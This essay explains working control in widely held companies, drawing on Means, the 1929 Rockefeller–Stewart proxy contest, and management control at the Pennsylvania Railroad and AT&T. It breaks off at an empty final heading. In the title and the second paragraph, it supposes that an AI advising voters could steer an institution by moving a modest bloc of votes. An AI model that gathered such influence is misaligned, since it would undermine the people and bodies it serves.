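# Working control: how small blocs of votes control widely owned companies, and how little influence an AI might need to steer an institution

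## Shares, votes, proxies and the meaning of working control

Working control is the power to choose most of a company's board of directors while holding less than half of its votes. It depends on dispersed ownership, in which the other shares are split among thousands of people and funds, none with a large part of the votes. A shareholder with a fifth of the votes, sometimes less, can win election after election because many of the other owners do not vote or sign their votes over. People in business already used the phrase when the economist Gardiner Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, made it part of a general account of who runs large companies. He and the lawyer Adolf Berle expanded that account into a book the following year.

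The same question applies to artificial intelligence. An institution here means any body in which many people hold the formal power to decide, such as a company's shareholders, a legislature or a committee. AI systems now advise some of those people. If the rest are scattered and inattentive, an AI that reliably moved a modest bloc of votes (votes cast the same way, whether held by one person or several) might steer the whole body without commanding a majority. Means compared control of a company with sovereignty in politics, which many people can hold in different degrees.

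### Electing a board

A company's shareholders do not run its business. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, part of the state law that governs many of the largest American companies, a board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do. Whoever picks the directors therefore has an indirect say over nearly everything the company does.

Shareholders vote on directors once a year. Each share carries one vote unless the company's charter, its founding document, provides otherwise. The default rule in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* is plurality voting, in which the candidates with the most votes win. When two full slates compete, the slate with more than half of the votes cast normally fills every seat. An unopposed candidate needs only a single vote, according to *Spotlight on Proxy Matters*, a guide for investors from the Securities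 and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator. Many large companies now require a majority even for unopposed directors. This makes less difference than it seems to, because under either rule a company may refuse a defeated director's resignation and keep the person on the board, according to *Market Overview* by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on their votes.

Cumulative voting, which is rare, helps minority shareholders by letting them put all their votes on one candidate. A holder of just over a tenth of the votes cast can then be sure of one seat on a board of nine. A staggered board helps incumbents by putting only some of the seats up for election each year. If a third come up at a time, a challenger has to win two annual elections to gain a majority.

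The votes cast decide an election, and they are usually well below the number that exist. Turnout is the share of all votes that holders cast. As turnout falls, a shareholder who has 20 per cent of all the votes and always uses them accounts for a larger share of the votes cast.

| Turnout | Votes needed to win (just over) | Needed from other holders | As a share of the others' votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
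| 100% | 50% | 30% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% | 17% |

The table stops at 50 per cent because, by default, a Delaware company needs a quorum, meaning a majority of its shares present or represented, before a meeting can do business. A company may lower the quorum to one third. At a meeting that only just reached that level, a holder with a little over a sixth of all the votes could win alone.

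In practice, institutions such as pension funds vote far more of their shares than individuals do. Tae, Callan and Donowitz, in *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments*, used the records of Broadridge, the company that handles voting for most American brokers and banks. In the 2025 season, individual investors voted 28 per cent of their shares and institutions voted 76.6 per cent. At those rates, a company with 30 per cent of its shares held by individuals and 70 per cent by institutions would have a turnout of about 62 per cent, close to the third row of the table. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reported that individuals owned 6 billion more shares the following year and voted 2 billion more. That is one vote for every three added shares, so their overall rate cannot have risen far. Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key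 Stats and Performance Ratings* gives a higher figure, an average quorum of 84 per cent, but a quorum includes every share present or represented at the meeting, whether or not anyone votes it on the directors.

### Proxies, and who pays for them

Few shareholders attend the meeting. Most vote by proxy, authorising someone else, often a member of the company's management, to cast their votes. In the 1920s this gave the proxy holder almost unlimited discretion. Means described a shareholder who could sign his vote over to a "proxy committee" that management had chosen, stay silent, or attend in person with a vote too small to matter. Shareholders today can give instructions on each item on the proxy card and change their votes until the poll closes, and federal rules prescribe much of what the proxy documents contain.

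The board still runs the process, and the company pays for its campaign. Every year the board sends out cards asking for proxies, partly to reach the quorum and partly to prevent what Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting*, a chapter in an online law textbook, calls a "coup" by a minority shareholder. A rival who wants other directors must start a proxy contest, a competing campaign for the same votes, and spend its own money on lawyers, filings, letters and advertising. Means had already noticed that those in control could charge the cost of defending their position to the corporation. A challenger with 5 per cent of the shares therefore pays for all of its own campaign and, as a part-owner, bears a twentieth of the cost of the board's.

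Contests that reach a vote are rare. According to EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026), only one contest at a company worth 250 million dollars or more had reached a vote by 1 June 2026. The challenger won the single seat it sought, at the grocery chain Ingles Markets. Six others ended in settlements over the same period, and the challenger gained at least one seat in five of them. In the first quarter of 2026, activists (investors who buy a stake to press for changes) won 41 of their 45 board seats by settlement. A count of contested votes therefore understates how often boards give way. A large, well-known investor may get what it wants by making a credible threat, an option a small holder lacks.

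### Ownership, control and management

Means began by separating ownership, control and management, which people tend to run together when one person owns and runs a business. He defined ownership as an interest in the enterprise, meaning that the owner stands to gain or lose by what happens to it. Control is power over the enterprise, and management is the action of running it day to day. In his example, a child who inherits a business has nearly all the interest and almost no power, while the guardian has great power and little interest. Someone who has never acted or been expected to act can still be an owner, but nobody would call them a manager.

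Everyone in a company has some power, from the president to the office boy, but Means kept the word "control" for the major powers. His practical test was that control lies with whoever has "the actual power to select the board of directors (or its majority)", whether that power comes from a legal right to the votes or from pressure on those who have them. He allowed for exceptions, such as a bank that chooses no directors but dictates policy to a company deeply in debt to it.

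He then distinguished five types of control, but warned that no sharp line divides them. The percentages below are the rough cut-offs he used to classify the 200 largest American companies of 1929.

| Type | What those in control have | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Almost complete ownership | 80% or more of the stock, as the Ford family had at Ford | Legal |
| Majority control | More than half of the stock | Legal |
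| Control through a legal device | A majority of the votes, or something near it, for a small part of the investment | Legal |
| Minority control ("working control") | A large minority of the votes, usually 20% or more | Factual |
| Management control | A negligible stake, plus the power to name the proxy committee | Factual |

The first three kinds of control rest on a right to cast most of the votes, so the holder wins even if every other shareholder votes the other way. Under minority or management control, a united opposition would win, but those in control keep their position because the other owners are numerous and seldom act together, and no rival holding is large enough to gather them. Means described working control as the ability to attract enough proxies from scattered owners to make up, with one's own shares, a majority at the annual election. Management control needs no substantial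 holding. The managers choose the people who collect the proxies, and those people elect the directors, so in effect the managers choose their own successors.

Facts can change in a way that legal rights do not, and Means called factual control "more precarious". He also thought it became more secure as a company grew. Nobody could realistically have bought a majority of General Motors in 1931, and only the very wealthy could have paid to write to its hundreds of thousands of shareholders. The main threat to a controlling minority was its own management. The minority relied on managers it had appointed to collect the proxies. This reliance went unnoticed in quiet years, but a quarrel between the two sides might expose it.

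Factual control is also hard to observe. Means classed the United States Rubber Company as minority-controlled by the Du Pont family, who held 14 per cent of the voting stock in early 1928, according to a newspaper. Ownership was widely spread at the time, and a year later the company had about 26,000 shareholders. No document recorded that the family was in control, and Means's supporting evidence was circumstantial. The family had formed a company to hold its shares, and a director of the Du Pont chemical company had become president of the rubber firm. Means conceded that in many companies even the insiders did not know which of several influences was dominant.

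### Legal devices compared with working control

The third type, control through a legal device, is the easiest to confuse with working control because both let a small owner run a large company. A legal device makes a majority of votes cheaper to acquire, whereas a holder with working control doesn't need a majority.

The most common control device among the very large companies of the 1920s was the pyramid. A person buys just over half of one company, which owns just over half of a second, which owns just over half of a third. The person then controls all three companies with only about an eighth of the money invested in the third, and each further layer roughly halves that share. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to assemble a railway system, controlling eight major railways with combined assets of more than 2 billion dollars through an investment of less than 20 million. Their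 money represented 51 per cent of the capital in the top company but less than 1 per cent in the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, lower in the pyramid.

Other promoters kept control by issuing shares with unequal votes. When the car maker Dodge Brothers sold stock in 1925, the preferred shares and four-fifths of the common shares carried no vote for directors. The investment bank Dillon Read needed only 250,001 voting shares, worth less than 2.25 million dollars, to control a 130-million-dollar company. The utility group Cities Service sold H. L. Doherty & Co. a million one-dollar preferred shares, each with twenty times the vote of a common share.

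The Cities Service shares carried only 27 per cent of the votes, however. Means placed them among the legal devices, but Doherty's control also depended on the other votes being widely dispersed. Nearly 378,000 people held the common stock and another 81,000 held preferred stock. The Van Sweringen pyramid also relied partly on dispersion, because the brothers held the Alleghany Corporation, one of its middle layers, through a large minority stake. In practice, owners often combined a legal device with scattered shareholders, and both reduced the money they needed for control.

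### Why scattered owners stay passive

All of this assumes that small shareholders will not organise, and each has little to gain by doing so. Consider someone with 10,000 dollars' worth of shares in a company worth 100 billion, or one ten-millionth of it. Suppose that better directors would add 1 billion dollars to the company's value. The holder's part of the gain is 100 dollars, and the holder gets it without voting, provided that enough others vote. The holder's vote is worth something only if it decides the result. Even if the chance of that were one in a hundred thousand, which is high for so small a holding, the vote would be worth a tenth of a cent on average. Reading the documents carefully takes an evening, so it is reasonable for the holder not to bother. Lawyers call this rational apathy.

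Leading a proxy contest is even less worthwhile. If a contest over the same billion-dollar improvement cost 10 million dollars and were certain to succeed, a challenger would need 1 per cent of the company, a stake of 1 billion dollars, to break even. With an even chance of success, it would need 2 per cent. The other shareholders would share in any gain without paying for the contest.

Large funds can affect the result of a vote, but their managers keep little of the gain. If a fund held 5 per cent of the company, its clients would gain 50 million dollars from the improvement. A manager charging a yearly fee of 0.05 per cent would earn an extra 25,000 dollars a year. Open Casebook explains that an index fund has even less reason to spend money studying a vote, because rival funds own the same shares and share the gain, while the fund that did the work bears the expense. Institutions do vote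 most of their shares, but investigating a vote costs much more than casting one.

Passive owners help whoever already holds a bloc. Those who don't vote lower the number of votes needed to win, and those who sign the board's card add to the board's total. Tae and colleagues found that directors in the 2025 season received an average of 91.8 per cent of the votes cast, and that only 473 of 22,797 received less than half. These figures don't distinguish contented shareholders from inattentive ones, and many were probably both.

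Shareholders are apathetic in this way because campaigns are expensive, so their apathy can lift when somebody else pays. A shareholder who would never organise a campaign may still read a letter and sign the proxy card inside, especially after a scandal or a heavy loss. A challenger whom shareholders trust, and who has enough money to send the letters, can sometimes collect votes that had gone unused for years.

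## Standard Oil of Indiana, 1929: 14.5 per cent of the shares wins a contested vote

In March 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. forced out the chairman of the Standard Oil Company of Indiana by winning a proxy contest with 14.5 per cent of the shares. His father had founded the Standard Oil trust, and the Indiana company was one of its successors. According to Means, Rockefeller had been in substantial control of the company for years before its chairman defied him. The company had about 58,000 shareholders and more than 9 million shares, so most shareholders had small holdings, although some held large blocks.

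### How the quarrel began

The dispute grew out of the Teapot Dome scandal, in which the Secretary of the Interior, Albert Fall, took bribes in return for drilling rights on the US Navy's oil reserves. In 1927 Senate investigators traced some of the bribe money to a shell company called Continental Trading. *“Battle of the Century” in Whiting* (Banik, 2020), a local history of the fight, describes how four oil executives set up Continental in 1921, bought oil through it at 1.50 dollars a barrel, and resold the oil at 1.75 dollars to the companies they ran. The executives took the profits in government bonds, at the expense of those companies' shareholders. One of the four was Colonel Robert W. Stewart, chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana since 1918.

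In February 1928 Stewart told a Senate committee that he had not personally received any of the bonds and knew nothing about their distribution. On 24 April he told the same committee that he knew what had happened to 759,500 dollars' worth of them. He said they were his part of the profits, but that he had put them in trust and was "simply the conduit". Three days later Rockefeller wrote to ask for his resignation, which Stewart had promised to give on request. Time's *Rockefeller v. Stewart*, a magazine report from 1928, printed the two answers beside Rockefeller's letters.

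Stewart stayed on as chairman. On 30 April Rockefeller asked him to call a special meeting of shareholders at thirty days' notice, and Stewart's office replied that "no meeting of stockholders or directors is contemplated", as Time reported. Rockefeller had to wait for the next annual meeting, on 7 March 1929, more than ten months after his first letter. Even with working control, he had no quick way to remove a chairman who refused to leave.

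Stewart was tried for contempt and for perjury over his Senate testimony and acquitted both times, according to his obituary in the Annals of Iowa. Rockefeller was therefore asking shareholders to apply a stricter standard than the criminal courts did. Banik was wrong to write that nobody ever prosecuted Stewart in connection with the scandals.

### What each side had to work with

Every director supported Stewart, and he refused to let Rockefeller use the company's proxy machinery, the cards and mailings that normally gathered shareholders' votes for the board's candidates. Those mailings would have helped keep Rockefeller's preferred directors in office in an uncontested year, but in 1929 they were used against him, so he had to pay for his own system of collecting votes.

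Stewart also had support among the employees, who had an obvious reason to side with the management they worked for. He had encouraged them to buy stock, and about 16,000 had done so, more than a quarter of all the shareholders. He could also point to the company's growth. By his account, its value had risen from 175 million dollars when he took over to 900 million.

During the campaign the board declared a 50 per cent stock dividend and a cash dividend of 1.125 dollars a share, which Time took as a reminder that these directors could put profits in shareholders' hands. The stock dividend gave each holder one new share for every two already held, so everyone's fraction of the company and of the votes stayed the same. The cash came to only about 10 million dollars on 9.28 million shares. Banik put the whole distribution at 332 million dollars, so nearly all of that was presumably the market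 value of the new shares. Means understood that a stock dividend has little effect on the value of a holding, but he still thought its psychological effect might be great.

Rockefeller's advantages were his stake, his money and his name. He paid for letters asking the shareholders for their proxies. He hired Charles Evans Hughes, a former governor of New York and Secretary of State, to guard against technical mistakes, and Hughes's team published a 69-page case against Stewart. Most of the big-city newspapers took Rockefeller's side. His father used his influence to win over the owners of large blocks of stock.

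Rockefeller's office also promised that he would not change the company's policies if he won, according to Time. This probably mattered to shareholders who liked their dividends, because they could vote against Stewart without voting against the business strategy that had produced them. The contest became largely a judgment on Stewart's conduct.

Four days before the meeting, Rockefeller's side reportedly claimed a majority of the votes and Stewart's side claimed a majority of the shareholders, and both turned out to be right.

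### The vote

Means took the totals from the *New York Times*. A Press Association report of the meeting, *Battle of Oil Giants*, gave the same result in round numbers.

| | Shares | Part of the votes cast | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Stewart | 5,519,210 | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| For Stewart | 2,954,986 | 34.9% | 31.8% |
| Not voted | 810,492 | – | 8.7% |
| Outstanding | 9,284,688 | | 100% |

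Rockefeller's 14.5 per cent came to about 1.35 million shares. The two sides together cast 8.47 million votes, so he needed just over 4.24 million to win. If his whole stake voted for his side, he needed another 2.89 million, or about 41 per cent of the 7.13 million votes that other people cast. He got 4.17 million of them, or about 59 per cent. His total, including his own stake, was also about 59 per cent of all the votes in existence. Banik wrote that the winner needed more than half of all the shares issued. By that stricter test, Rockefeller needed about 46 per cent of the other votes cast, which he also exceeded.

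Means's note shows that Rockefeller's 14.5 per cent covers shares held through members of his family and through charitable institutions. These holders had reason to vote together, but they were separate legal owners. If any of them abstained or voted for Stewart, Rockefeller must have won more support from the other shareholders than the calculation suggests.

Turnout was 91 per cent, so Rockefeller, with 14.5 per cent of the shares, needed 41 per cent of the other votes cast. At a turnout of 60 per cent, he would have needed only about 34 per cent. An open fight therefore reduces the advantage that a controlling minority gets from other shareholders' apathy, because letters, newspaper coverage and rival requests for proxies bring in votes that would otherwise go unused.

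Rockefeller's side would have won even without his shares, by 4.17 million votes to 2.95 million. The result is therefore weak evidence that a holder of 14.5 per cent can impose a decision on an unwilling majority. It is better evidence that such a holder can bring a question to a vote against the management's wishes and persuade enough other shareholders to win.

Shareholders who backed Stewart outnumbered those who backed Rockefeller by roughly two to one, according to Banik. On these figures, the average Rockefeller supporter held nearly four times as many shares as the average Stewart supporter, or almost three times as many if Rockefeller's own stake is excluded. Stewart had argued that a few rich holders should not override thousands of small ones, but he conceded during the count that he had lost "if the vote is taken by shares".

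In Means's account of minority control, votes like Rockefeller's other 4.17 million come from scattered owners, whereas the two later accounts put more weight on large holders. The *Annals of Iowa* obituary attributes the victory to large blocks of stock that eastern investors controlled, and Banik described a delegation of about 200 big eastern shareholders at the meeting. Neither account breaks the vote down by size of holding, and the obituary covers the contest in one sentence, so the proportions are uncertain. But the headcount fits the later accounts. Rockefeller wrote to everybody, yet a good part of his majority probably came from a fairly small number of wealthy people, whom he and his father could approach directly.

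### The stake as a nucleus

Means concluded from cases like this one that a large minority stake is a nucleus around which somebody can gather enough proxies to make a majority. The stake gives its owner a head start in the count and a reason to pay for a campaign. If the company was worth the 900 million dollars that Stewart claimed, Rockefeller's holding was worth about 130 million, and a 1 per cent rise in the company's value would have brought him 1.3 million.

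Brian Cheffins, a professor of corporate law at Cambridge, argued in *Opening History's Shareholder Activism Black Box* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that one shareholder's willingness to step forward can do much to end the passivity of the others. A large stake gives a shareholder a reason to act first.

A 14.5 per cent bloc gives working control only while no other holding is large enough to rival it. Suppose one of Rockefeller's backers had held a stake as large as his and had sided with Stewart instead. With every other vote unchanged, Stewart would have won by 4.30 million votes to 4.17 million. Two equal blocs on opposite sides cancel out, and the side that gets more than half of the remaining votes wins. A 14.5 per cent stake then gives no advantage beyond the means and motive to campaign.

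The other weakness is dependence on the managers, which Rockefeller discovered when Stewart refused his request. Stewart was by then secure enough to answer "I don't know, and I don't care" when the senators asked what Rockefeller might think of his conduct.

Rockefeller kept control after losing the managers' support, but exercising it became much more expensive. He could no longer rely on the company's own proxy routine. Removing the chairman should have taken only a letter, but it took ten months and a national campaign to persuade shareholders who in other years had simply signed the board's proxy card. A controlling minority with less money or a weaker complaint might have let the chairman stay.

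### How much depended on Rockefeller himself

Means asked whether men with less prestige and financial power could have kept control with 15 per cent, and whether Rockefeller himself could have done it with appreciably less. He gave no firm answer, but he thought the fight probably marked the dividing line between minority control and management control.

Rockefeller's support among the other voters was about 18 percentage points higher than he needed to win. Somebody with the same stake could have lost three in ten of those votes and still won narrowly. A smaller stake would also have been enough if the others had voted as they did, since they favoured his side anyway. But Means argued in part that Rockefeller's name and money had helped to attract their votes, so they cannot be treated as fixed. In the spring of 1928, just after his letters to Stewart became public, a speaker at a national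 business banquet introduced Rockefeller as a defender of high standards in business. An unknown investor who accused Stewart of dishonesty would first have had to show that he himself could be trusted.

Stewart was an unusual opponent, in ways that could have helped or hurt the challenge. He had given a Senate committee two contradictory accounts of 759,500 dollars in bonds, but he also had a strong financial record and 16,000 employees among the shareholders. It is hard to tell from a single election which of these mattered most.

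J. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote in *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the fight influenced discussions of control without a majority for decades. He noted that Berle and Means treated 15 per cent as the probable floor for a shareholder acting without the management's support, before adopting 20 per cent as a more reasonable cut-off. The vote does not establish a floor, because Rockefeller won by more than 2.5 million votes, almost twice the size of his holding. A narrow win would have suggested that his stake was close to the minimum.

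Later research suggests that Rockefeller was less exceptional than Means feared. Cheffins searched the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* for the years 1900 to 1949 and found 279 proxy contests at American public companies. Control of the board was at stake in nearly three-fifths of them. The challengers achieved everything they wanted in more than a third of the contests and part of it in just over an eighth. Cheffins attributed some of the contests to the sizeable stakes common in the period, whose holders could fall out with managers as Rockefeller did.

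Challengers with no detectable long-standing connection to the company did better than the rest, which is some evidence against the idea that only an established figure like Rockefeller could win. But people tend to start expensive contests when they expect to succeed, so the success rate overstates the chances of a typical shareholder with a grievance. Cheffins's totals also do not separate the contests by size of stake, so Means's question about 15 per cent remains open.

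## The Pennsylvania Railroad and the 200 largest companies: control by managers who own almost nothing

At the end of 1929, the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad owned 0.34 per cent of the company, about a fortieth of Rockefeller's share of Standard Oil of Indiana. The twenty largest holders together owned 2.7 per cent, and no director or officer owned as much as 0.1 per cent. Shareholders still elected a board every year, but nobody had a large enough stake to build a majority around. Means concluded that the managers were in effect choosing the board, and the railway was his clearest example of management control.

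These figures are more reliable than most from the period because a committee of the House of Representatives looked for the real owners wherever the official list of shareholders showed a broker or a nominee (someone who holds shares on another person's behalf) with a large number of shares. Before that correction, the top twenty seemed to own 3.6 per cent, because a broker's account that pools many customers' shares looks like one big holder.

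The twenty holders on the corrected list had little in common. The largest was a provident and loan association for the railway's own employees. William M. Potts of Wyebrooke, Pennsylvania, came next with 0.20 per cent. Below him were insurance companies, family estates, brokerage houses, a charity and an association of English investors. The support of all twenty would not have helped a challenger much. At a turnout of 60 per cent, they would have needed nearly 48 per cent of everyone else's votes to win, compared with 50 per cent for a challenger with no shares.

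### How the proxy committee renews the board

The directors already in office appoint a proxy committee and choose candidates for the coming year, who may be the directors themselves. The company then mails every shareholder a card inviting them to sign their votes over to the committee. Some sign, a few attend the meeting, and many do nothing. At the meeting the committee casts all the votes it has collected for the board's candidates. The winners take office, and the following year they appoint the next committee.

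If holders of 50 per cent of the shares return their proxy cards, holders of 5 per cent vote some other way, and the rest don't vote, the committee casts ten of every eleven votes. Means calculated that the Pennsylvania's 19 directors together owned at most 0.7 per cent of the shares, and probably much less.

A shareholder who dislikes the directors can do little alone. The railway had 196,119 shareholders, according to Lipartito and Morii in *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History*, so the average holding was about 59 shares. Anyone who voted that many at the meeting faced a committee with millions of votes. The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, in which the pope appoints the cardinals and the cardinals elect the next pope.

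The comparison leaves out shareholders' legal right to elect somebody else. Because of that right, the committee has to collect its votes again every year, and each signer could refuse or sign a rival's proxy card. Colonel Stewart lost in 1929 even though he had the company's proxy machinery and the whole board behind him.

### Revolts against the managers

Means thought management control was comparatively secure where shares were widely spread, but he recorded cases in which managers lost it or came close. In 1929, a minority group of shareholders expelled the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, who had become very unpopular, allegedly by trying to turn their customers into vegetarians. In such revolts, shareholders form a protective committee that recruits scattered owners until it can outvote the managers. The new managers then have the same advantages the old ones had, and removing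 them takes another revolt.

In 1929 the managers of the steelmaker Youngstown Sheet and Tube faced a threat from a group under Cyrus S. Eaton, which had recently built up a minority stake. They responded by trying to merge the company into Bethlehem Steel, which would have ended Youngstown's independence. Most of them would presumably have kept their jobs under Bethlehem but were unlikely to under Eaton. Litigation followed, and the merger did not go through.

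The managers of a Baltimore utility, Consolidated Gas, Electric Light and Power, found a cheaper defence when a minority stake began to grow. They set up a voting trust, in which shareholders hand their votes to trustees for a fixed period, and used it to break up the threatening minority. After a year they ended the trust and went back to ordinary management control.

Managers of a very large company had less to fear from a buyer like Eaton. A 10 per cent stake in the Pennsylvania would have been about 1.15 million shares, nearly thirty times its largest existing holding. Managers were more likely to lose control after a failure bad enough to unite the small shareholders, as at Childs. Means gave only a handful of examples, which show that managers could lose control but not how often they did.

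### Who controlled AT&T

Means also used the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) as an example. No shareholder owned 1 per cent of it, and the twenty largest together owned 4.6 per cent, before any correction for shares held by brokers and nominees.

Between 1905 and 1907 the financier Clarence Mackay bought about 5 per cent of AT&T, four times as much as the next largest owner had, and asked for a seat on the board. He pointed out that none of the 18 directors personally owned more than 2,000 shares. The company's president, Frederick Fish, consulted the directors and turned him down. Fish replied that every director had to serve all the shareholders, and that it would be unwise to give any one interest its own representative. Mackay answered that on this theory it would be better if directors owned no stock at all. In the 1930s the Federal Communications Commission, the American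 telephone regulator, treated the episode as a case of managers shutting out an owner.

Besides proxies, the directors had the votes of the 36 per cent of the stock that the company itself held, which they controlled through a trust agreement. A bloc of that size wins alone at any turnout below 72 per cent, so Mackay's 5 per cent had little chance whatever the small shareholders did. AT&T's leaders therefore depended only partly on the inattention of scattered owners.

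The historians Lipartito and Morii also question whether the people defending AT&T were managers in the usual sense. They describe a struggle among insiders, some of them bankers, in which one group of financiers kept out another. T. Jefferson Coolidge, an investment banker among the directors, wrote that the Mackay companies' interests were "opposed to ours". His Old Colony Trust Company had sold the securities of a rival telephone firm, Erie, and when Erie collapsed he helped AT&T buy Erie's stock cheaply. Mackay wanted to connect AT&T to his telegraph company, Postal, whose rival Western Union owned stock in several AT&T subsidiaries.

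This is good evidence that bankers had a say in who joined the board, but weaker evidence that they ran the company. Fish was the one who answered Mackay, and a banker can help with an acquisition without being in charge. Means used the category "joint control" for companies in which groups with different interests shared power, and he suspected that it was more typical of big companies than his count suggested. The quarrel also took place more than twenty years before that count, and AT&T grew from about 7,000 shareholders in 1900 to more than 400,000 by the early 1930s.

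A broader version of the banker argument appeared in the 1960s and 1970s, when bank trust departments, which invest clients' money and often vote the shares, had become large holders. David Kotz (1978) put 52 of the 200 largest companies under bank control. He counted control as "partial" where a bank could vote 5 per cent and no other shareholder had 10 per cent. Cheffins and Bank (2009) rejected the argument in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, finding that trust departments usually supported managers and sold the shares when dissatisfied. They also cited the economist Edward Herman, who argued that bankers mostly sat on boards because the company's own leaders had invited them. The same objection applies to AT&T, where Coolidge's seat does not show who had put him there or whether he could have removed Fish.

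### Counting the 200 largest companies

To find out how common management control was, Means listed the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929 and tried to establish who controlled each one. They were 42 railways, 52 utilities and 106 industrial companies, and together they owned nearly half of all non-financial corporate assets.

Where no one had a majority or a legal device for control, Means usually classified a company by the size of its largest holding. He drew the line between minority control and management control at roughly 20 per cent. He knew of no dominant stake above 5 per cent in any company he put under management control. He usually treated companies whose largest holding was between 5 and 20 per cent as jointly controlled, and in the final totals he counted each as half minority-controlled and half management-controlled. Only five companies had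 to be split this way.

He made exceptions in the middle zone, including United States Rubber. A Belgian group had 18.1 per cent of Allied Chemical and Dye's stock and three of its ten directors, and he classed the company as doubtful but presumably minority-controlled.

Means's rule for chains of companies affected the results more. If one railway owned 30 per cent of another and was itself controlled by its managers, Means counted the second railway as minority-controlled in the first instance but as management-controlled "ultimately", and his totals use ultimate control. The second railway's own managers still had to answer to a 30 per cent shareholder. The rule makes sense for asking whether people who own little control the wealth, but it overstates the number of companies without a large shareholder.

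| Ultimate control, 1929 | Share of the 200 companies' wealth | Share of the companies by number |
|---|---|---|
| Almost complete ownership | 4% | 6% |
| Majority control | 2% | 5% |
| Control through a legal device | 22% | 21% |
| Minority control | 14% | 23% |
| Management control | 58% | 44% |
| Bankrupt, run by a receiver | negligible | 1% |

On these figures, the average management-controlled company was more than twice as large as the average minority-controlled one, which fits Means's view that control separates from ownership as companies grow. The separation was strongest among railways, where managers controlled 62 per cent of the companies and 79 per cent of the assets. Among industrial companies, management control and legal devices together covered only 54 per cent of the companies and 57 per cent of the wealth.

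Means had reasonably definite information for nearly two-thirds of the 200 companies. For others he relied on newspaper reports, and for some on what he called general "street knowledge". He described many of his classifications as careful guesses and considered those for industrial companies the least accurate. He had classified the railways of 1927 before the House committee published its ownership study, and when he compared the two he found almost no errors. That supports his method for railways, which had to disclose more than industrial companies did.

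The evidence for the largest category, management control, was thin. Berle and Means put about 88 companies in it in their 1932 book. Cheffins pointed out in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation* that they had direct evidence that no shareholder had 20 per cent in only 21 of these companies, about a tenth of the 200. In the rest, they presumed that the managers were in charge, or the large shareholder was itself a management-controlled corporation.

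### The government's recount

In 1940 the Temporary National Economic Committee (TNEC), which Congress and President Roosevelt had set up to investigate economic power, published a better-documented study. Its staff used legal powers to identify the twenty largest shareholders in each of the 200 largest companies. They set no fixed percentage for control, but counted a group as controlling a company if it had a sizeable part of the shares, or if it had a smaller part but was represented in the management and the other shares were widely scattered.

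By this test 61 companies, or 31 per cent, had no centre of control. Families controlled 77, other corporations controlled 56, and families and corporations jointly controlled 6. The TNEC concluded that wide dispersion was "more apparent than real".

According to Cheffins and Bank, the economist Robert Gordon (1945) reexamined the same data with a narrower idea of a controlling owner. He removed 24 companies that other corporations controlled through majority ownership or leases, which left 176. The TNEC had found a dominant group in 118 of these. In 60 of the 118, the group held less than 30 per cent, and in 33 of those 60 the stake belonged to two or more families or companies. Gordon concluded that probably less than a third of the 176 had a small, compact group in control through its own shares.

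So the same records supported both the claim that owners controlled 70 per cent of the largest companies and the claim that they controlled less than a third. The difference came largely from how much stock a group needed to count as controlling a company, and whether several families counted as one group. Three families that own 8 per cent each form a 24 per cent bloc only if they reliably vote the same way, and a list of holdings can't establish that.

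Lipartito and Morii used the TNEC's data to argue that the Pennsylvania and AT&T were exceptions. In 78 per cent of the largest companies, the top twenty holders together owned at least 10 per cent of the stock, and the median was 18.5 per cent. The largest single owner had less than 1 per cent in only 3 of the 208 companies with data, and half or more in 32. Only ten companies had more than 100,000 shareholders. These figures are strong evidence that the Pennsylvania was not typical of its time. They are weaker evidence that owners controlled the other companies, since a top-twenty total has the same weakness as Gordon's combined families.

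### Later counts and their cut-offs

After the war, better disclosure allowed researchers to repeat the exercise. The economist Robert Larner (1966) applied the 1929 method to the 200 largest companies of 1963 but lowered the threshold for minority control to 10 per cent. Jean-Marie Chevalier (1969) studied the 200 largest manufacturers of 1965 and accepted 5 per cent if the holder also had a seat on the board. Lawrence Pedersen and William Tabb (1976) searched 597 large companies for any single party with 5 per cent, or managers who together held that much. Herman (1981) also used 5 per cent, but only for holders he judged to be a controlling group. Cheffins and Bank gathered the results, which appear here beside the two earlier counts.

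| Count | Year of data | Line for control by an owner | Companies with no such owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 1929 | Roughly 20% | 44% |
| TNEC | 1938 | None fixed | 31% |
| Larner | 1963 | 10% | 85% |
| Chevalier | 1965 | 5% and a board seat | 40% |
| Pedersen and Tabb | 1970 | 5%, any party | 15% |
| Herman | 1974 | 5%, controlling group | 83% |

Larner's choice of cut-off cannot explain why the proportion of management-controlled companies nearly doubled, because a lower cut-off makes it harder for a company to qualify. Ownership had probably dispersed a good deal between 1929 and 1963, but the 1929 figure is uncertain, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

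Chevalier's data came from only two years after Larner's, but he found less than half as much management control. Some of the gap is due to his sample, which left out railways and utilities, but most of it is probably due to the 5 per cent threshold. Cheffins and Bank regarded 5 per cent as the lowest realistic threshold, because a smaller stake is unlikely to decide a vote. They speculated that most of the companies in such studies would probably have counted as management-controlled at 10 per cent.

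The gap between 15 and 83 per cent reflects more than the choice of percentage. Pedersen and Tabb counted any party with 5 per cent and drew partly on a congressional survey of bank holdings, so a bank that owned 5 per cent for its clients and always voted with the managers could count against management control. Herman asked whether the holder was in a position to control. That is closer to what Means meant by control, but it relies more on the researcher's judgment.

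### How many American companies have a large shareholder?

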